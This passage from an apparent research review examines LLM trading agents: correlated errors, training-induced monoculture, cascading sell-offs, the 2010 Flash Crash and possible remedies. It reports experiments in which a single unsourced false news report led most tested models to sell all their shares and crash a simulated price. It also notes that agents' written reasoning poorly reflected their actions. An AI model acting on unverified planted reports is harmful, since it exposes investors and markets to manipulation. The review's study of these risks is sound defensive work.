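Ross and colleagues then put LLM agents in a simulated stock market for 100 rounds. The share's fundamental value started at $100, rose to $120 in round 33 and fell to $90 in round 66. Each agent saw an imprecise estimate of that value, along with recent prices and its own cash and shares. The other participants were noise traders, which buy and sell at random, and a market maker.

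More LLM traders brought the price closer to fundamental value with all three models tested. The table shows the results when LLM agents had replaced all the noise traders. Tracking error is the average distance between price and value.

| Model | Extra shares ordered per dollar of mispricing | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
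| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most capable of the three on both general measures and left the largest error, apparently because it traded the most cautiously. With only three models, though, chance alone would produce this ordering one time in six.

Agreement was useful here because the agents' shared view was roughly true. In the last experiment, every agent also read eight pieces of market commentary each round. In the neutral version, the comments were generic and conflicting, and every order the agents placed moved the price towards fundamental value. In the false version, all eight comments were claims that the value estimate was 25–30% too high.

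If an asset's value has just risen to $120 and its price is still $100, an agent should buy. But an agent that believes $120 is 25% too high values the asset at $96 and sells. In markets with only LLM traders and false commentary, the tracking error was five to seven times that of a market with only noise traders. Gemini 2.0 Flash's orders pushed the price in the right direction 68% of the time, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

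Agents can score near 50% without trading at random. An agent that consistently trades towards $96 gets the direction right when the price is below $96 or above $120, and wrong in between. Someone who had read the commentary could have predicted these errors. The market was therefore badly wrong, but it may still have been predictable.

There are several reasons not to read too much into the size of the effect:

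- There were only three runs per condition, and five in the experiment without commentary.
- The commentary told agents to trade on the lower estimate. The experiment therefore partly measures whether models follow instructions in their prompts, which they are trained to do.
- The error was common to all agents by design, since they all read the same comments. Agents on different models would have read them too, so the result does not show that similar models caused the damage.
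- No people took part. Human traders who heard eight analysts agree for 100 rounds might also have started selling.

The lack of a human group matters most when comparing markets of agents with markets that include people. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, Henning and colleagues found that LLM agents' trading strategies varied less than people's. This makes it plausible that people's responses to false commentary would also be more mixed, but nobody has run this experiment with people.

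### How false reports reach trading agents

Real news is rarely as one-sided as that commentary, but many agents may read the same false report. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviews 15 academic designs for LLM trading systems. Fourteen take news as an input, but none of the papers describes a system that both records where a report came from and checks it against a second source before trading.

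Many such designs divide the work among several agents. One might summarise the news, others discuss it, and the last one place the order. If every agent depends on the same report, none of them has independent evidence that it is true, even though they seem to check each other's work. When Wang and Saxena added analysts' summaries and a cautious risk manager to the prompt, the two models they tested still sold in most cases.

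The main test gave three models a position of 300 shares and presented them with 108 market situations. Half included a single unsourced report of bad news about the company.

| Model | Sold after the false report | Response to price changes without news |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 77% | Never traded |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 100% | Often sold after large falls if already losing money |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 100% | Often bought after falls with a new position, sometimes sold if losing money |

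When the three models sold after the report, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. They behaved almost identically when they saw the news but quite differently when they saw only prices. A firm that compared them on price data would have concluded that their behaviour was diverse, which was true for that kind of data. As in the forecasting markets, models' behaviour in calm periods may be a poor guide to how they react to shocking news.

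The models reacted differently to some false reports. Wang and Saxena also showed them four hoaxes that had moved real markets. On two of these, gpt-5.6-luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions and usually explained that the report needed confirmation, while the other two models sold in at least 90% of theirs. Using a mix of models would have helped with these two reports, but not with the one in the main test.

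A test that uses well-known hoaxes may make a model look more sceptical than it is, because recognising an old hoax is easier than judging a new one. Gemini was far less likely to sell when it could connect a report to a famous hoax, and some of its replies referred to the original event.

Wang and Saxena simulated a market with 400 agents that traded as the models had, to see how these decisions would affect a price. With the agents, the false report lowered the price by an average of between 9.5% and 9.6% at its lowest point, compared with 0.1% without them. The price then recovered within minutes as other traders bought. Each simulation used copies of a single model. The market was about as deep as that of a thinly traded stock, so the same number of agents would affect the price of a heavily traded stock much less.

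The agents' selling also pushed the price too low when the bad news was true. When the share's value fell by 8%, the agents all sold their whole positions, which pushed the price a further 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. Requiring a second source prevented the fall after the false report, unless the second source repeated the mistake. It would not help when the news is true, so Wang and Saxena recommend limits that operate outside the model for that case.

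### Training that makes forecasters agree

Shared news can make agents react together, but copies of a model can also make the same mistakes without it. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) traces these shared mistakes partly to how developers train LLMs.

In one prediction market, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The price of an answer rose as agents bought it, and the software turned prices into probabilities. Each agent saw the current prices and bet on an answer only if its confidence in that answer was higher than the price. The errors of any two agents had a correlation of 0.70.

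Dividing σ² by the variance of the average gives the number of independent forecasters that a group is worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten agents whose errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.70 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. That number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4, so adding agents makes almost no difference. Begin and colleagues confirmed this with markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents. The markets were right between 66.0% and 69.6% of the time, and accuracy did not rise with the number of agents. A single agent was right 70.2% of the time. These differences are within the margin of error, so the markets were probably no worse than one agent, but the additional agents did not improve accuracy.

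Preference optimisation is a training step that teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, according to people or another model. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model, from before and after this step:

| Tulu 3 model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error correlation before | Error correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 64.4% | 66.7% | 0.56 | 0.80 |
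| 70 billion parameters | 67.9% | 78.1% | 0.47 | 0.75 |

This is better evidence of a cause than a comparison of unrelated models, because the later version starts from the earlier one. It also shows that making each agent more accurate can increase their shared error. An answer is either right or wrong, so an agent that is wrong with probability p has an error variance of p(1 − p). For the larger model, this variance falls from 0.218 to 0.171 after the training step because the agents are wrong less often. But the floor, ρ times the variance, rises from about 0.101 to 0.128 because when one agent is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

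The questions probably exaggerate the correlation. They come from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and models tend to repeat misconceptions they learned from their training data. People hold these misconceptions too, but the experiment had no human traders whose errors could be compared with the models'. The models are also small and old by current standards, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the exact numbers.

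### How much different models help

In Begin and colleagues' tests of four small models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and Zhipu, using different models reduced the correlation. It averaged 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models.

Ross and colleagues' appendix explains why it does not fall to zero. They divide each agent's leftover behaviour into a part that everyone in the market shares, a part that only agents on the same model family share, and a part unique to the agent. Everyone might share the same news, for instance, or reach a limit on cash at the same time. If a large market contains K equally common families, the variance that never cancels is

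(variance shared by everyone) + (variance shared within a family) / K

Begin and colleagues' averages imply that all agents share about 40% of the variance and that agents on the same model share a further 28%. The table shows values calculated from these figures with the formula, assuming that all the families are equally similar to one another.

| Model families in the market | Variance that never cancels | Worth in independent forecasters |
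|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 54% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 47% | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | 40% | 2.5 |

Adding a second model family gives half of the total improvement possible from using different models. Each further family adds little, and even with an unlimited number of families, the market would predict less accurately than three independent forecasters.

Begin and colleagues give a more optimistic estimate, that ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, but they apply the lower correlation between different models to every pair. In a market of five Llama and five Qwen agents, 20 of the 45 pairs share a model, which reduces the estimate to about 1.9. Giving ten Llama agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, raised the number from about 1.6 to 2.1 with no loss of accuracy. A simple change of prompt may therefore help about as much as adding a second supplier.

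Newer models seem to offer less diversity. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports error correlations among 15 models of 0.53 within a provider's family and 0.46 across families on a broad set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. The within-family figures compare different models, such as a large and a small Claude, so they do not show how similar the errors of copies of one model are. The small differences between the within-family and cross-family figures suggest that someone who already uses two Claude models would gain little by replacing one with a Gemini.

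Two markets with the same average correlation between agents' errors can also differ in how often every agent is wrong at once, which is the greatest danger to a market. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%). A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on about 2%. However, 17 is a small count, and mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

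Forecasts of real events show even higher correlations. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro contrasts with the 0.1 to 0.3 reported for human forecasters in earlier research. All three models tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen.

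That contrast is probably too strong. If two people independently give an event a 20% chance and it happens, both are off by 80 percentage points, so surprises create correlated errors even among forecasters who have nothing in common. A fair comparison would need forecasts from individual people on the same 568 questions. Spiro had only the combined forecast of a human community, which was much more accurate than any of the models.

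Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, tracked daily Buy or Sell calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock, all three calls were Buys about 96% to 97% of the time. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent ones.

The models' unanimity almost guarantees the near-perfect correlation, because identical calls on the same stock must be right or wrong together. The sample also excludes every case in which a model chose to hold. DeepSeek was less uniform than the headline figure suggests, since 27.5% of all its calls were Sells, compared with 1.8% of Claude's. Still, the models made these calls live, so they could not have already seen what the stocks did next.

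Zhang's result also shows a limit of the variance formula, which assumes that errors average zero. If every model is too optimistic by the same amount every day, that bias has no variance, and averaging the models does not reduce it.

### Different models installed, similar orders sent

Even a market with a good mix of models can lose its diversity when only some of the models trade. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with five agents running on each of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They changed only the wording of a company's announcement.

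Mistral agents traded at 14% of their opportunities when an announcement of layoffs gave only the facts, and at 75% when it also included an explanation. Their share of all orders in that round rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, although they were still a third of the agents. Across the 30 markets, a surplus of 54 sell orders became a surplus of 55 buy orders.

The effect on total demand was hard to foresee. In another test, about a company issuing new shares, the wording had an even larger effect on which models traded, but the surplus of sell orders fell only from 29 to 26 because the models' changes happened to offset one another. In a larger follow-up with six new events, adding one favourable and one unfavourable comment to the same facts shifted an average of 21% of trading decisions between model families. A second set of wordings shifted 14%, and in three of the six events different families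 gained than with the first set.

This unpredictability is different from the kind a shared error causes. Someone who knew every model in the market and how each usually traded could still get the direction of demand wrong because a press release had an extra paragraph. The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may be less sensitive to wording. Li and Bandyopadhyay also kept prices nearly fixed, so the experiment shows a change in orders but not its effect on prices.

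### When crowding costs the agents money

Traders who all buy the same thing get worse prices, which gives them a reason to do something else, so the problem might correct itself. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) tested whether LLM agents respond to that kind of incentive, using a game in which an odd number of agents each choose one of two sides and those on the less popular side win.

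A stronger model can profit by predicting which side weaker agents will favour and choosing the other, but only while few agents do this. Suppose weaker agents choose the popular side 60% of the time and stronger ones avoid it 80% of the time. If f is the share of stronger agents, the two groups balance when

0.2 × (1 − f) = 0.6 × f

This gives f = 25%. Above that share, the stronger agents become the crowd and start to lose, unless they find a way to act differently from one another.

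Chong and colleagues ran a pilot with 11 agents, some on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent had a small, uncertain advantage. Two or three Pro agents had no advantage, and six did worse than the Flash-Lite agents. Giving each agent a private random number, which it could have used to choose differently from the others, did not restore the advantage, because few agents based their choice on it. The pilot is only weak evidence that Pro was predicting the crowd, because a simulated group that followed a shared rule and ignored the crowd produced the same reversal.

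People seem to be better than LLMs at avoiding the same choice. Chong and colleagues cite an experiment in which two players earned more by choosing differently from each other. Pairs of copies of the same LLM made the same choice 27% of the time, compared with 4% for pairs of people.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on LLM trading agents, describes experiments at the Federal Reserve in which LLM agents copied others less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. Such agents can still crowd together, because agents that reason alike will reach the same conclusion from the same information. The survey found no study that had applied standard measures of herding to live agent trading.

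*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a live record, and it comes from a company that ran such a market. It describes about 3,500 agents that traded 12 speculative cryptocurrency tokens with users' real money for 21 days. All ran on the same Qwen model, though their owners could adjust settings and write their own strategies. On March 1, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour.

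Their portfolios also became more alike. Early in the run, the tokens that both agents in a pair held made up an average of 30% of the tokens that either held. Later, the average was 47%. Shared reasoning could explain this, but so could the design of the market. Trading started with only 12 tokens, and the company periodically removed the weakest one. With fewer tokens to choose from, portfolios would have overlapped more even if the agents had picked at random.

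## How fast selling spreads, and what people can see of it

In the false-report experiment, agents sold together because they had all read the same bad news. Selling can also spread among agents that have read no news, if each sells when its losses reach a set limit. A fall in the price brings one agent to its limit, its sale lowers the price further, and that brings the next agent to its limit.

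### How one sale triggers the next

Suppose five agents each hold 10,000 shares priced at $100. Each agent sells all its shares if the price falls to its limit, and the limits are $98, $97, $96, $95 and $94. The price impact, or how far trading moves the price, is $1 for every 10,000 shares sold, and no new buyers arrive. Bad news then lowers the price to $98.

| Agent | Limit | Price when it sells | Price after its sale |
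|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $98 | $98 | $97 |
| 2 | $97 | $97 | $96 |
| 3 | $96 | $96 | $95 |
| 4 | $95 | $95 | $94 |
| 5 | $94 | $94 | $93 |

The news lowered the price by $2, and the selling lowered it by another $5. If the news had lowered the price only to $98.01, nobody would have sold. If the third agent's limit had been $95.50, the selling would have stopped at $96. Anyone with a list of the limits could work this out in advance, but the price record does not show limits that the price has not yet reached.

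An LLM agent may not have an exact limit. If its prompt tells it to reduce risk when losses become serious, even its owner can't be sure at what price it will sell, and that price may change from one run to the next.

Many risk rules sell a little after every fall instead of everything at once. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, gives a formula for how far this kind of selling goes. Let κ be the extra fall that agents' sales cause for each $1 fall in the price. The extra fall causes more sales, which lower the price by κ², and so on, so the total fall is

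1 + κ + κ² + κ³ + … = 1/(1 − κ)

κ depends on the product of the agents' share of the market, the part of their wealth under such a rule, how much they sell after a given fall, and the price impact.

If κ is 0.5, selling doubles the original fall. At 0.8, the total fall is five times the original, and at 0.95 it is 20 times. Forecasts therefore become unreliable as κ approaches 1. Someone who estimates κ at 0.90 when it is 0.95 will expect half the fall that occurs. If κ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the price falls until something outside the formula stops it.

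In practice, price impact tends to grow with the square root of the amount sold, so selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far. This makes a large wave of selling fade sooner than the formula suggests.

Rules like these existed long before AI agents. Kohli notes that when US share prices crashed in October 1987, investors had $60–90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, which used formulas to sell shares as prices fell.

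### The 2010 Flash Crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell 573 points in five minutes and then regained 543 in about 90 seconds, according to *Opening Statement at the SEC Open Meeting* (Schapiro, 2010). Mary Schapiro chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading. The crash shows how automated traders can react to one another in a live market, although LLMs played no part in it.

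The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the crash together and traced it to the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted an edited summary of their report.

Worries about European debt had already unsettled the market. Waiting orders to buy the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. Then a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. Its selling program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, though the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

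| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling. High-frequency traders are among the first buyers. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have built up. The E-mini falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%. |
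| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon starts to rise. |
| About 2:51 | The selling program finishes. |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices. |

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade very rapidly and rarely hold much for long. Near the bottom of the crash, they were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. This raised the trading volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts, and the selling program responded to higher volume by selling faster. Its target was 9% of volume, so 27,000 contracts of trading allowed it to sell about 2,400 more. The program ignored the price, but higher volume could still speed up its selling.

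*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses account-level records to study these firms' behavior. The 16 most active accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on the day of the crash or the three days before it, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. The relationship between their trading and price changes was the same during the crash as before it, but it changed for slower market makers.

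A forecast based on the previous three days would have correctly predicted how the most active traders behaved but missed the crash, because the size and speed of the order they were reacting to had changed.

When the pause began, the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts. It kept selling as the price rose, and the market absorbed the remaining 40,000 once buyers returned. This suggests that a shortage of buyers contributed as much to the worst of the fall as the size of the order did.

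Trading in individual shares then went wrong in a different way. Many firms' systems had stopped automatically when prices moved too far, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. Some suspected faulty data, and others feared a catastrophe they had not heard about yet. With so few buyers left, sales that ordinary investors had set to trigger at a certain price, like those in the five-agent example, pushed some shares down further. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those of minutes earlier, including some at a penny and others at $100,000.

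### Where LLM agents fit on speed

Gensler (2010), then chair of the CFTC, told the US Senate in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler* that market-making programs can submit orders within microseconds. LLM agents are far slower. Kohli describes an investment agent that reads the news, forms a view, checks the risk and trades within seconds. This timing is not a measurement, and the actual time depends on the model and how long it reasons.

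An LLM agent that takes five seconds per decision could have acted about 50 times in the four and a half minutes of steepest decline during the 2010 crash, but only three times in the final 15 seconds. The pause in trading would have given it time for one decision. It could easily have added to the selling that led to the bottom, though it would have been too slow to join in the rapid trading there.

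People were even slower. Some firms that switched to manual trading that afternoon had to limit themselves to a few securities because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

An LLM agent can also hand its order to a faster program. In 2010, someone chose the mutual fund company's selling program and its settings, and the program then ran on its own. If an LLM agent made the same choice, its response time would hardly matter. The agent might take several seconds to make a mistake, but the program could then act on it much faster.

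Crowding doesn't require millisecond speeds either. The cryptocurrency agents that crowded into one token took up to an hour to do so. That is slow for a trading program, but it gives a risk manager little time to notice the pattern, find out why it is happening and get permission to stop it.

Competition could push agents to respond faster. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where LLM agents buy on behalf of customers and other LLM agents sell for businesses such as restaurants and building contractors. A customer's agent searches for a business, exchanges messages with its agent, receives proposals and pays.

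All the models tested strongly favoured the first proposal they received. As a result, response speed gave 10 to 30 times as much advantage as quality. A business in such a market would have good reason to choose a quick model over a careful one and to remove any step where an employee approves the offer.

The marketplace sells services, so its results are not direct evidence about falling share prices. The models also date from 2025, and later ones may wait longer to compare offers. But the bias shows that even agents that are slow by the standards of financial markets can start competing on speed, because a seller only has to reply sooner than its rivals.

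### Investment agents that sell together

Kohli's main experiment simulates agents that manage people's savings. Each agent forms views on 20 large US stocks, adjusts its client's portfolio and checks it against risk rules every day. The simulation starts from real stock returns for 1990 to 2022 and adds the effect of the agents' trades. The agents follow formulas and are not LLMs, but Kohli sets how similar their views are using Ross and colleagues' estimate for real LLMs.

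Half the agents have a volatility target, which cuts a client's investments when recent price swings grow, and 30% have a drawdown rule, which halves the investments when the portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak. Clients also consult their agents more often after large market moves, which leads to more trading then.

Kohli measures how far the agents' trading lowers the whole market over five days. In the worst 1% of periods, it lowered the market by more than 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5%, and 2.2% when they managed 15%. These falls were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with a traditional automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, with the reviews spread over different days. The estimates are rough. At a 5% market share, the ratio was 1.82, give or take 0.79.

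The number of AI suppliers made no clear difference to these market-wide falls. When agents share a view, they mostly sell some stocks to buy others, which crowds individual stocks but hardly changes total investment. Many agents reduce their total investment at once only when the risk rules make them do so.

The way agents were divided among suppliers mattered much more when one supplier's model failed. Kohli made every agent on one supplier's model too pessimistic for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that supplier had about 80% of the agents, 0.67% when it had 40%, and 0.19% when it was one of ten equal suppliers. When all suppliers had the same error at once, the market fell by about 1.2% to 1.3%, regardless of the number of suppliers.

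The first of these findings depends on keeping the risk rules separate from the AI models. In Kohli's simulation, the same formula decides when to cut investments, whichever model the agent uses. In Wang and Saxena's tests, the LLM itself decided whether to sell after a false report, and one model sold less often than the other two. In a market where LLMs make this decision, the choice of supplier could affect market-wide selling even without a failure.

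Kohli's results on synchronised liquidation also show little feedback from agents' sales to further selling. In the version most favourable to a selling loop, the estimated κ was only 0.06, so agents' sales would have enlarged an initial fall by about 6%. That estimate may be too low, because it compares sales with the previous day's return, while volatility targets respond to price swings over a longer period. Still, Kohli concludes that outside volatility triggers most of the volatility-target selling. The agents sell together mainly because they react to the same volatility, and only a little because they react to the effects of one another's sales.

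This makes the danger greatest in fast crashes. Kohli replayed historical sell-offs with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the fast 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points, on top of a 39.7% fall. But they made the slower 2008 decline 1.5 points shallower, because they sold early and began to buy back before the market reached its lowest point.

### Which remedies worked in the simulation

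Kohli tested several changes with agents managing 5% of the market. The table shows their effect on the measure of severe market-wide falls.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI suppliers | No measurable change |
| Random variation in each agent's views | Between no change and 12% worse |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Trades spread over ten days | 36% smaller |
| Different risk settings for different agents | 52% smaller |
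| Daily cap on agents' trading after a surge | 27% to 59% smaller |
| Five-day trading, different settings and a cap | 63% smaller |

Varying the agents' risk settings works because they no longer all sell at the same point, so the market has time to absorb one group's sales before the next group starts. Moving one limit stopped the selling in the five-agent example for the same reason. Random variation in agents' views doesn't do this, because it leaves the shared risk rules in place. It also makes agents trade much more, which costs their clients money.

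The strictest cap worked partly because it restricted trading on 54% of days, which would be hard to accept in a real market. In the combined remedy, a looser cap was active on only 0.7% of days because the other two changes had already removed most of the surges. Clients' returns, adjusted for risk and trading costs, did not measurably fall.

The best remedy depends on the rule that causes the selling. When every agent had a volatility target, giving the agents different settings reduced the falls by 65%, while slowing their trading reduced them by 19%. When every agent had a drawdown rule, slower trading reduced the falls by 34%, and different settings reduced them by 8%, a difference small enough to have been chance. A regulator who knew that agents were selling together but not which rule they followed could easily choose the weaker remedy.

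When Kohli varied 14 of the model's assumptions, the combined remedy still reduced the falls by between 59% and 70% each time. But the simulation has no traders who anticipate the agents' sales. If agents spread their selling over five days, others could learn the pattern and sell ahead of them. Kohli acknowledges that such traders might either worsen or dampen the falls.

### Why the 2010 explanation took months

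Two weeks after the Flash Crash, investigators were still considering six groups of possible causes. Schapiro testified in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010) that they had found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, but could not yet rule these out. The crash had lasted minutes, and the final report came out nearly five months later, on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page.

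Much of the delay came from having no standard system to combine the exchanges' records. More than 19 billion shares had changed hands that day on several exchanges, and each collected data in its own way. Schapiro told the SEC that its monitoring technology was often as much as two decades behind that of the firms it regulated. She proposed a single record tracking every order across the US share markets.

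The futures regulator, the CFTC, could start sooner because it had every trade and position by the next morning. But those records did not include cancelled orders. The CFTC had to request them separately, and the file for the main E-mini contract alone held more than 14 million messages. The trading records also listed account numbers without the owners' names, though staff had identified many of the more active traders by hand.

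Even complete records would not have explained why firms stopped trading. Investigators learned about the automatic stops and the fears behind them by interviewing the firms. Some details remained in dispute for years. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the data company Nanex argued that the mutual fund company's program had never placed orders that would trade immediately. Two researchers later found that half of the program's sell orders were of that kind.

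Investigators would also find an LLM agent's orders harder to explain than those of the 2010 selling program. That program's rule could be stated in a sentence, and it explained why the program sold faster as volume rose. To explain an LLM agent's order, investigators would need the agent's prompt, the data it received and the exact version of the model. If the firm had not saved these, nobody could reconstruct the decision. Even with all of them, running the model again might produce a different order.

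### What prices can reveal about feedback

In Kohli's simulation, a regulator would not have spotted trouble earlier by watching how much prices moved. The market's annual volatility rose only from 19.5% without agents to 19.7% when they managed 15% of it, because their effect was concentrated in a few bad weeks.

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) proves a more general version of this result. The model has two markets of equal size, and news arrives at random in both. In one, agents trade in the direction of the last price move, and in the other they trade against it. The last move is equally likely to have been up or down, so agents in either market push the price up as often as down. Volatility, trading volume and the frequency of large falls are therefore the same in both markets.

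The order of price moves is very different when agents follow the last move than when they trade against it. If the agents' trades move the price as much as a typical piece of news, a run of falling prices lasts an average of 6.3 periods when they follow the last move and 1.2 when they trade against it. Anyone can tell the two markets apart by counting how often a move is followed by another in the same direction, which happens 84% of the time in the first market and 16% in the second.

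With a push that strong, five periods are enough to identify the right market at least 95% of the time. If the push is a tenth as large, it takes more than 400 periods. The agents would also have to keep the same strategy throughout, and some agents in the forecasting experiments did not. So the test works best on strong, stable feedback, and could miss a market where agents have only just begun to follow the trend.

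*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) examined hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026. It found no significant tendency for price moves to continue or reverse from one hour to the next. Falls of more than 2% clustered slightly, which the paper attributes to alternating calm and turbulent periods rather than to predictable price moves.

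The study also trained three kinds of trading agent on these prices. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning, and were not LLMs. Trend-followers had the most frequent but shortest spells of heavy losses, while agents rewarded for constant trading had the fewest but longest. Each agent trained alone, and its trades had no effect on prices, so the experiment can't show feedback between agents. It was also a small pilot, with one training run for each setup.

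Aldridge's theory explains why the trend-followers' short spells of losses can be misleading. An agent that sells half of a full position after each fall holds nothing after two falls, so its losses stop. But its sales help to keep the price falling for everyone else. A regulator who judged agents by their individual losses might consider trend-followers fairly harmless, even if they were prolonging every decline.

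### Who can see what

Who can see what varies between markets and has changed since 2010, but the E-mini shows how unevenly information is spread. The last row applies to a firm that runs an LLM agent today.

| Observer | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The public (E-mini, 2010) | Completed trades and waiting orders near the current price | Who placed them |
| The CFTC (2010) | Every trade and position by the next morning, and all orders on request | Many account owners' names, and the reasons for orders |
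| A firm with an LLM agent | Its own agent's prompts, written reasoning and orders | Other firms' prompts, risk limits and models |

The firm that runs an agent sees it in the most detail, but a selling loop depends on limits spread across many firms. Reading its own agent's reasoning may not help the firm much either, because what agents wrote in the auction and pricing experiments was an unreliable guide to what they did.

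Kohli proposes a measure that combines the agents' total daily buying and selling with public prices and an estimate of price impact, so it doesn't require seeing inside any agent. Across 80 simulated markets that Kohli had not used to fit the forecast, the measure explained 56% of the variation in later severe falls, while the concentration of AI suppliers explained none. Each firm would submit only a total, with random noise added, so nobody would learn what an individual client had bought or sold.

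Under the proposal, someone still has to decide which orders come from AI agents, but an order looks the same whether a person, an older program or an LLM placed it. In the live cryptocurrency run, researchers could count the agents buying one token because the company that ran the market had the records, while an outsider would have seen only a surge in buying.

This also makes live cases harder to identify. Kohli had to use a simulation because, as of October 2026, data on trading by AI agents like these did not exist at scale. Until such data exist, a real sell-off caused by LLM agents could easily be mistaken for one started by people or older programs.

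## How predictability compares with markets that include people

Researchers running a laboratory market know which orders come from LLM agents, because they decide who trades. Several teams have given LLM agents tasks that people had done in earlier experiments. In some of these markets, the agents followed economic theory more closely than people did. But their behaviour depended heavily on the model and the prompt, and experience with people was a poor guide to how the agents would respond to new rules.

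Hardly any of these experiments put people and agents in the same market, so most of the evidence on the claim is indirect.

### Prices near fundamental value

Henning and colleagues used a stock market in which human traders tend to create bubbles. Each trader starts with 4 shares and 100 units of cash. A share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 each period, with equal probability, while cash earns 5% interest. After 30 periods, every share is exchanged for 14 units of cash. The average dividend of 0.7 divided by 5% is also 14, so a share is worth 14 throughout. Paying more than that makes sense only if the buyer can later resell the share at an even higher price.

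The researchers ran 19 markets with people and three with each of six LLMs. Each LLM market had 20 copies of the same model. The table expresses their measure of mispricing as a typical distance between the price and 14.

| Traders | Typical distance from 14 | What the price did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Stayed close to 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Stayed close to 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Fell well below 14, then recovered |
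| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Rose modestly, then fell below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Rose and crashed |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Rose steadily without a crash |
| People | 20.7 | Formed a large bubble |

Theory predicted the price far better in the LLM markets. Even GPT-3.5, the worst of the six models, stayed about four times closer to 14 than people did. The human figure also slightly understates people's error, because it comes from the average price across all 19 markets, which cancels some of the individual markets' errors.

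However, the six models missed 14 in different ways. Someone who knew only that LLMs were trading could not have predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay the same. All six models are now old, and later experiments found bigger bubbles. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, prices rose above fundamental value in the early rounds and then fell, much as they do among people, in both single-model and mixed markets. In the forecasting market, o3-mini and OLMO-Think produced average prices about twice as high as human groups did. Prices close to theory therefore seem to be a feature of particular models in particular markets rather than of LLM agents in general.

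### Following a signal or following the crowd

In economics, traders herd when they ignore their own information and copy what others have done. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee tested whether LLMs do this by repeating a 2009 experiment on 32 financial professionals.

An asset starts at a price of 50. If news has arrived, the asset is worth either 0 or 100, and traders receive private signals that are right 70% of the time. A white signal points to 100 and a blue one to 0. Each round, one trader buys, sells or does nothing, and a market maker adjusts the price. Everyone can see the earlier trades.

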